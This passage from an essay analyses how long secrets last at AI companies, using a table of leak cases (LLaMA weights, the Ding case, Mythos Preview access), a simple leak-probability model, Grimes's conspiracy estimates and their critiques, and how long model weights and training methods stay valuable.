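Any count of government leaks leaves out the ones nobody has discovered. For decades, the public knew of two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass, a machinist. It learned of a third, Theodore Hall, when the Venona cables were released in the 1990s. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, more than 70 years after he worked there. Someone judging the laboratory's security from public information in 1960 would have known of only two of these four spies, and there may be others.

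Spies who were never caught probably differ from those who were. An agency is more likely to catch a spy who spends his money openly, talks to friends or works for a service whose files later become available. It is less likely to catch a careful spy who memorises documents and takes no payment, as Montes did. The known cases may therefore make spies look more careless and greedier than they are, and controls such as financial disclosure look more effective than they are.

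Secrets that are still secure are missing too, because outsiders can't list them. Bletchley Park and GCHQ's mathematics are famous examples of secrecy only because they are no longer secret. Anyone who looks only at secrets that have become public can easily conclude that nearly everything leaks.

Suppose an agency has 100 secrets. Twenty leak to the press, 20 leak to a foreign service without anyone noticing, and 60 stay safe, five of which the agency later declassifies. An outsider knows only about the 20 press leaks and the five declassified secrets, and so estimates a leak rate of 80 per cent. The agency knows about all 100 secrets but only 20 of the leaks, so it estimates 20 per cent. The true rate is 40 per cent. These invented numbers show how the public can overestimate the leak rate while the agency underestimates it. To correct its estimate, the agency has to discover the leaks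 it missed, and often the evidence comes from the foreign service's own records. British investigators needed a Soviet cable to find Fuchs, and the FBI needed a Russian file to find Hanssen.

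## What the cases show about how long secrets last

The table below compares the cases. No court has decided those marked "alleged".

| Case | What left or was at risk | Permission to reach it | Route out | Time to detection | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Apparently yes, as an approved recipient | Torrent posted on 4chan | Days at most | The post was public |
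| Mistral's early model, 2024 | Model weights | Yes, through a customer | Upload to a public site | Days at most | The upload was public |
| Anthropic's web drafts, 2026 | Nearly 3,000 documents | None needed | Default setting that made files public | Unknown | Press report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model, not its weights | Partly, through a contractor's employee | Guess at the model's online location | About two weeks | Apparently, journalists |
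| Google and Ding, 2022–23 | 1,255 documents | Yes | Text pasted into notes and uploaded | 587 days | His public talk, then a search of old logs |
| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 (alleged) | Executives' conversations | No | Hidden recorder | Two days for the device, up to a month for the recordings | Routine check |
| xAI and Li, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential documents | Yes | Copies on a personal system | At most 34 days | Unclear |
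| Apple and Chang Liu, 2026 (alleged) | Dozens of files | No, he had left | Fault in the login system | At most 151 days | Messages on Apple's laptops |
| OpenAI and an employee who returned to Apple, 2026 (alleged) | More than 100 files | Apparently yes | Personal accounts | At most 129 days | Search prompted by a lawsuit |
| TSMC, 2023–25 | Chip process details | Some had it, one borrowed an account | Photographs of screens | About two years | Routine monitoring |
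| OpenAI's safety researchers, 2026 (disputed) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, 2010–23 | Classified files and hacking tools | Mostly yes | Discs, drives, notes and printouts | 4 to 14 months | Publication, or a confession to a hacker |
| Ames, Hanssen and Montes, 1979–2001 | Intelligence secrets | Mostly yes | Documents and memory | 9 to 21 years | Tips, a Russian source, bank records |

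Most of these people had permission to access the material, and none of the published accounts involves broken encryption. The evidence was often in an organisation's own records long before anyone looked for it. Google had logs of Ding's uploads for 19 months, and the FBI had logged Hanssen's searches for his own name. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, but the footage meant little until staff found the recorder. As far as outsiders can tell, routine checks uncovered only two of the 11 company cases. In most of the others, something outside the monitoring system, such as a talk in Beijing or a rival's lawsuit, prompted investigators to search.

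How quickly a leak was detected depended heavily on what the person did with the material. Posting weights online revealed the leak, while the spies who worked for a foreign agency went undetected for years.

The dispute over OpenAI's three safety researchers adds almost nothing to this comparison, because the company's statement of 9 October alleged a "significant breach of trust" but gave no details (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

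The table leaves out undiscovered leaks and secrets that held, so it can't show how likely a secret is to last. Estimating that takes a different approach, which starts with how many people know the secret.

### A model of leak risk

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has the same small chance *p* of leaking it in any year. Each person keeps it for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the probability that all of them keep it for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). When *p* is small, this is very close to *e*^(−*Npt*), where *e* is about 2.718.

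With 2,000 people and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, *Npt* reaches 1 after five years, and the chance that nobody has leaked is 37 per cent. With 100 people, it is 95 per cent. The people in both groups are extremely trustworthy, as each has a 99.6 per cent chance of getting through a 40-year career without leaking. The larger group is more likely to have a leak only because it has more people.

People and years have the same effect in this formula, so a secret kept by 2,000 people for one year is as likely to leak as one kept by 100 people for 20 years. The chance of a leak reaches one half after ln 2 / (*Np*) years, which is about three and a half years for 2,000 people and 69 years for 100.

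Employees who leave still know the secret. If 1,000 people at a company know it at any time, and 15 per cent of them leave and are replaced each year, 1,750 people will have learned it after five years. Because that number grows steadily from 1,000, it averages 1,375 over the period, which gives 6,875 person-years of knowledge instead of 5,000. With the same *p*, the chance that the secret has survived falls from 61 per cent to 50 per cent.

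If *r* is the share of people replaced each year, the total after *t* years is *Nt*(1 + *rt*/2) person-years. Turnover therefore matters more the longer the secret has to last. Over ten years, it reduces the secret's chance of survival from 37 per cent to 17 per cent.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it treats someone who left four years ago as just as risky as a current employee. If what leavers know becomes useless after a year, the five-year total is only 5,675 person-years and the secret has a 57 per cent chance of surviving.

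### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from three real cases to find out whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. The cases were the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI.

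For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, then worked backwards to estimate the yearly chance. For PRISM, this is about 12 per cent for the whole group, or about 4 in a million for each of its 30,000 people. The last column below applies each estimate to the earlier example of 2,000 people keeping a secret for five years.

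| Case | People | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year | Five-year survival with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 96% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 96% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 9% |

Grimes used the lowest value, which favoured the conspirators. Even so, he found that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. To keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent for ten years, a group could have at most about 1,250 members.

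His formula uses the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, instead of the *Np* above. The two are almost equal for a group the size of a company when *p* is this low. But his version can never exceed one leak a year, so it understates the risk for enormous groups if people leak independently. With *Np*, the moon-landing hoax would reach the same chance of exposure in 1.8 years.

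The original paper also miscalculated the risk when the number of conspirators fell over time, because its formula applied the latest and lowest rate to all the earlier years. On some of its curves, the chance that a secret had already come out went down as the conspirators died. A reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time, as the turnover example above does. The main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

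In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins raised a different objection that is harder to fix. He argued that three cases, one of which gives a value more than 50 times the others, cannot support a general estimate. Chris Bauch, the journal editor who had handled the paper, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a fair defence of an argument that huge hoaxes would fail, since a low *p* makes hoaxes last longer. But a company that used the same number for that reason would be assuming that its own staff will keep quiet, so the defence works poorly there.

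Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which could make *p* too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted everyone at each institution, although many would have known nothing. This makes *p* too low, as Grimes intended. If only 3,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, *p* would be ten times higher and survival in the example would fall to 66 per cent. But if nine similar programmes stayed secret for just as long, that would lower *p* roughly tenfold. Nobody outside the agency can tell which correction is larger.

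Hagen also relays an objection from the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these secrets had discovered the wrongdoing and were not part of it. That objection matters less for a company, which has to worry about anyone who learns its secrets. The difference in motive matters more, because these three leakers exposed what they considered serious abuses. An engineer who knows an efficient training method usually has no such reason to reveal it, but a rival may offer her a very large salary.

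Later work did not supply a better estimate of *p*. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the old value but let the number of people who know the secret grow. In Grimes's calculation, a hoax involving about 53,000 public health staff took 171 weeks to reach a 50 per cent chance of exposure. When he added the rapidly growing number of COVID researchers, it took 50 weeks. An AI company that hires quickly and tells every new engineer about a secret has a similar problem.

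### Why a clean record proves little

Any forecast for an AI company depends on *p*, which nobody has publicly measured for such companies. Among Americans with clearances, there is roughly one known case of spying a year per million people. At that rate, the group of 2,000 would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its secret for five years, but the rate covers only vetted staff and known cases.

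A company can't get a precise value from its own experience either. Suppose 2,000 of its employees have kept a secret for five years. Even after those 10,000 person-years, *p* could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and at that rate the chance of getting through another five years without a leak is only 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed a leak, but Google hadn't noticed Ding's copying after a year.

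The model is still useful for comparing policies, because some comparisons don't require the true value of *p*. Halving the number of people who know a secret has the same effect as halving everyone's chance of leaking it, and is probably easier to verify.

### What the model gets wrong

People do not always leak independently. Chen got help from former colleagues at TSMC, and prosecutors allege that the three engineers charged in 2026 worked together as a family. If leakers always acted in groups of three and each person's *p* stayed the same, there would be a third as many separate leaks, and the chance of the secret surviving in the example of 2,000 people would rise from 37 to 72 per cent. Shared anger can also cluster leaks, since a reckless product launch might make dozens of employees consider talking in the same month. Such a company would have more years without any leak, but more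 leaks in the years when they did occur.

Differences between people have little effect on the overall forecast, which depends on the sum of everyone's risks, but they matter a great deal when a company decides whose access to remove. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 people account for half of the total risk. Keeping the secret from those 20 raises the chance that it lasts five years from 37 per cent to 61 per cent, while keeping it from 1,000 of the others raises it to only 47 per cent. But the company rarely knows who the 20 are, and most of the people its software flags will be innocent. It can more easily identify risky jobs, such as maintaining computer systems, and require two-party authorisation for everyone in them without guessing who is dishonest.

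The risk that a person will leak a secret also changes over time. In several of the lawsuits, the alleged copying happened just before or just after the employee left. Suppose current employees each have a *p* of 1 in 10,000, but each leaver has an extra 1 in 500 chance of taking the secret on the way out. In a group of 1,000 with 150 leavers a year, current staff would cause an average of 0.1 leaks a year and departures would add 0.3. The secret would then have a 14 per cent chance of lasting five years, even if people never leaked after leaving. A check that stopped half of the departure thefts would raise that chance to 29 per cent, while halving the risk from current staff would raise it to only 17 per cent.

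One leak doesn't necessarily end a secret, either. TSMC said that its process details reached a supplier and went no further. If one leak in ten reaches somebody who can use it, the group of 2,000 has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a harmful leak for five years. A leak can also reveal only part of a method, but a rival can learn more of it by hiring a few people who each know a different part.

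Finally, the model covers only people who already know the secret, but outsiders can also steal it. If they have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance that a secret known to 100 people lasts five years falls from 95 per cent to 74 per cent. Cutting the group to ten would raise it only to about 77 per cent and would hamper the work considerably. Once few people know a secret, the company should probably focus on keeping intruders out.

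### How controls weaken over the years

In practice, a company's controls tend to weaken unless somebody maintains them. The examples so far are based on the assumption that controls work as well in the fifth year as in the first.

Access accumulates because employees complain about missing permissions but rarely about unneeded ones. Jasmine Wang says she could not get OpenAI to remove an old permission even when she asked. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people with access to a project change jobs each year, and the company forgets to remove the old permission in one in five cases. After five years, 100 people would have access they don't need. A yearly review that caught nine out of ten of them would keep the number at about 22 or below. The review works only if managers consider each name, and a manager with 300 names may approve them all in a minute.

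Exceptions become permanent for a similar reason. An engineer may need a higher egress limit for a week to move data to a new building. Closing the exception afterwards could break something that now depends on it, while leaving it open causes no visible trouble. A company that grants one temporary exception a month and forgets to close a quarter of them will have 15 open after five years, any one of which could be enough for a thief.

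A design document may also be copied from one restricted folder into chat channels, backups, test systems and presentations. If the company sets the permissions correctly for 99 per cent of copies and mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one copy has the wrong permissions is 1 per cent for a document with one copy and 39 per cent for a document with 50.

New tools can weaken an old control even if nobody changes it. For example, a company-wide search assistant can bring up forgotten copies of documents. Controls can also weaken when investigators tire of false alarms, or when the engineer who understood why a rule existed leaves.

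These examples don't show how quickly controls weaken at a typical company. The 2016 audit of the NSA gives firmer evidence, but only about one organisation. Three years after Snowden's leak, the agency had still not effectively cut special privileges, although it had plenty of money and more reason than almost anyone to do so.

If weakening controls raised *p* by 20 per cent a year from 1 in 10,000, the group of 2,000 would have a 23 per cent chance of keeping the secret for five years, instead of 37 per cent. Controls can also improve, although organisations often improve them only after a leak.

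### How long AI secrets stay valuable

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that pace, a technique that halves the computing power needed is equivalent to about eight months of ordinary progress, and one that cuts it to a tenth is equivalent to about 27 months.

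This estimate measures how much a secret is worth, not how long it lasts. A rival might find the same technique next week, or might miss it for years while making equal progress in another way. The estimate also ends in 2023 and covers a period when AI companies published many of their methods. Progress may be faster now that AI helps with research, but greater secrecy may slow its spread.

The model can include independent discovery by adding its rate to the rate of leaks. Suppose rivals would find a training method after an average of one year, and insiders leak 0.2 times a year, as in the first example. The method then stays secret for an average of 1 / (1 + 0.2) years, or ten months. Perfect security would extend this by only two months. If rivals would need an average of ten years, the secret lasts an average of 3.3 years with leaks and ten without. Preventing leaks therefore helps most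 with discoveries that others are unlikely to make soon, which are probably rarer in AI than they were in GCHQ's early cryptography.

Openly released models also limit how long weights stay valuable. Once anyone can download an equally good model, a rival gains little by stealing the closed one. LLaMA's weights lost much of their value this way when Meta released Llama 2. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, for example, a closed model's ordinary abilities stay exclusive for about six months, however well the company protects the weights. The gap can be longer for some abilities, and stolen weights may still reveal how the company trained them.

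### Months for commerce, years for danger

A company often makes most of its money from a new method before competitors catch up. With 2,000 people and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, a secret has a 90 per cent chance of lasting six months. If it leaks, the company loses only the advantage it would have had in the remaining time. A method with a useful life of nine months would stay secret for an average of 93 per cent of that time. The company may reasonably decide that protecting the other 7 per cent is not worth slowing its research.

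Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, similarly argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, because the plotters need secrecy only until they get what they want.

A dangerous capability is different because it stays dangerous after a better model comes out. If an unguarded model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can probably still do so five years later. The average time the weights stayed secret therefore gives little reassurance, since a single leak near the end of the period can do the full harm. With the same *p*, a company that wants a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret can share it with about 1,000 people for six months, but only about 50 for ten years.

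Few companies could build and run a leading model with only 50 people who understand it. They can more easily limit who can copy its weights, which is the aim of Anthropic's and RAND's controls. If a dangerous capability depends on the weights, *N* is the number of people who could copy them out of the company, which may be small even if thousands use the model through an interface. If the danger comes from a short training recipe, *N* includes everyone who knows the recipe.

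Even good protection of the weights also can't stop others from developing the same capability. If the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report continued, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 180 in five years. Training that costs $100 million today would cost around $550,000, even without cheaper chips. This extrapolation is rough, and a dangerous capability may not follow the average trend, but it suggests secrecy can at best delay the spread of such a capability.

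The usefulness of the delay depends on what people do with it. If a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, a few months may be enough to fix many of the most important ones. Selected organisations got early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Preparing for a new kind of biological attack could take years, because it may require vaccines, protective equipment and factories to make them.

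The company also has less reason to protect the weights as time goes on. After a year or two the model may earn nothing, while storing it securely still takes money and staff time. Its file may end up in a cheaper archive with older controls, even though a thief could use it to do as much harm as before. Deleting unneeded copies would be cheaper than guarding them for another ten years.
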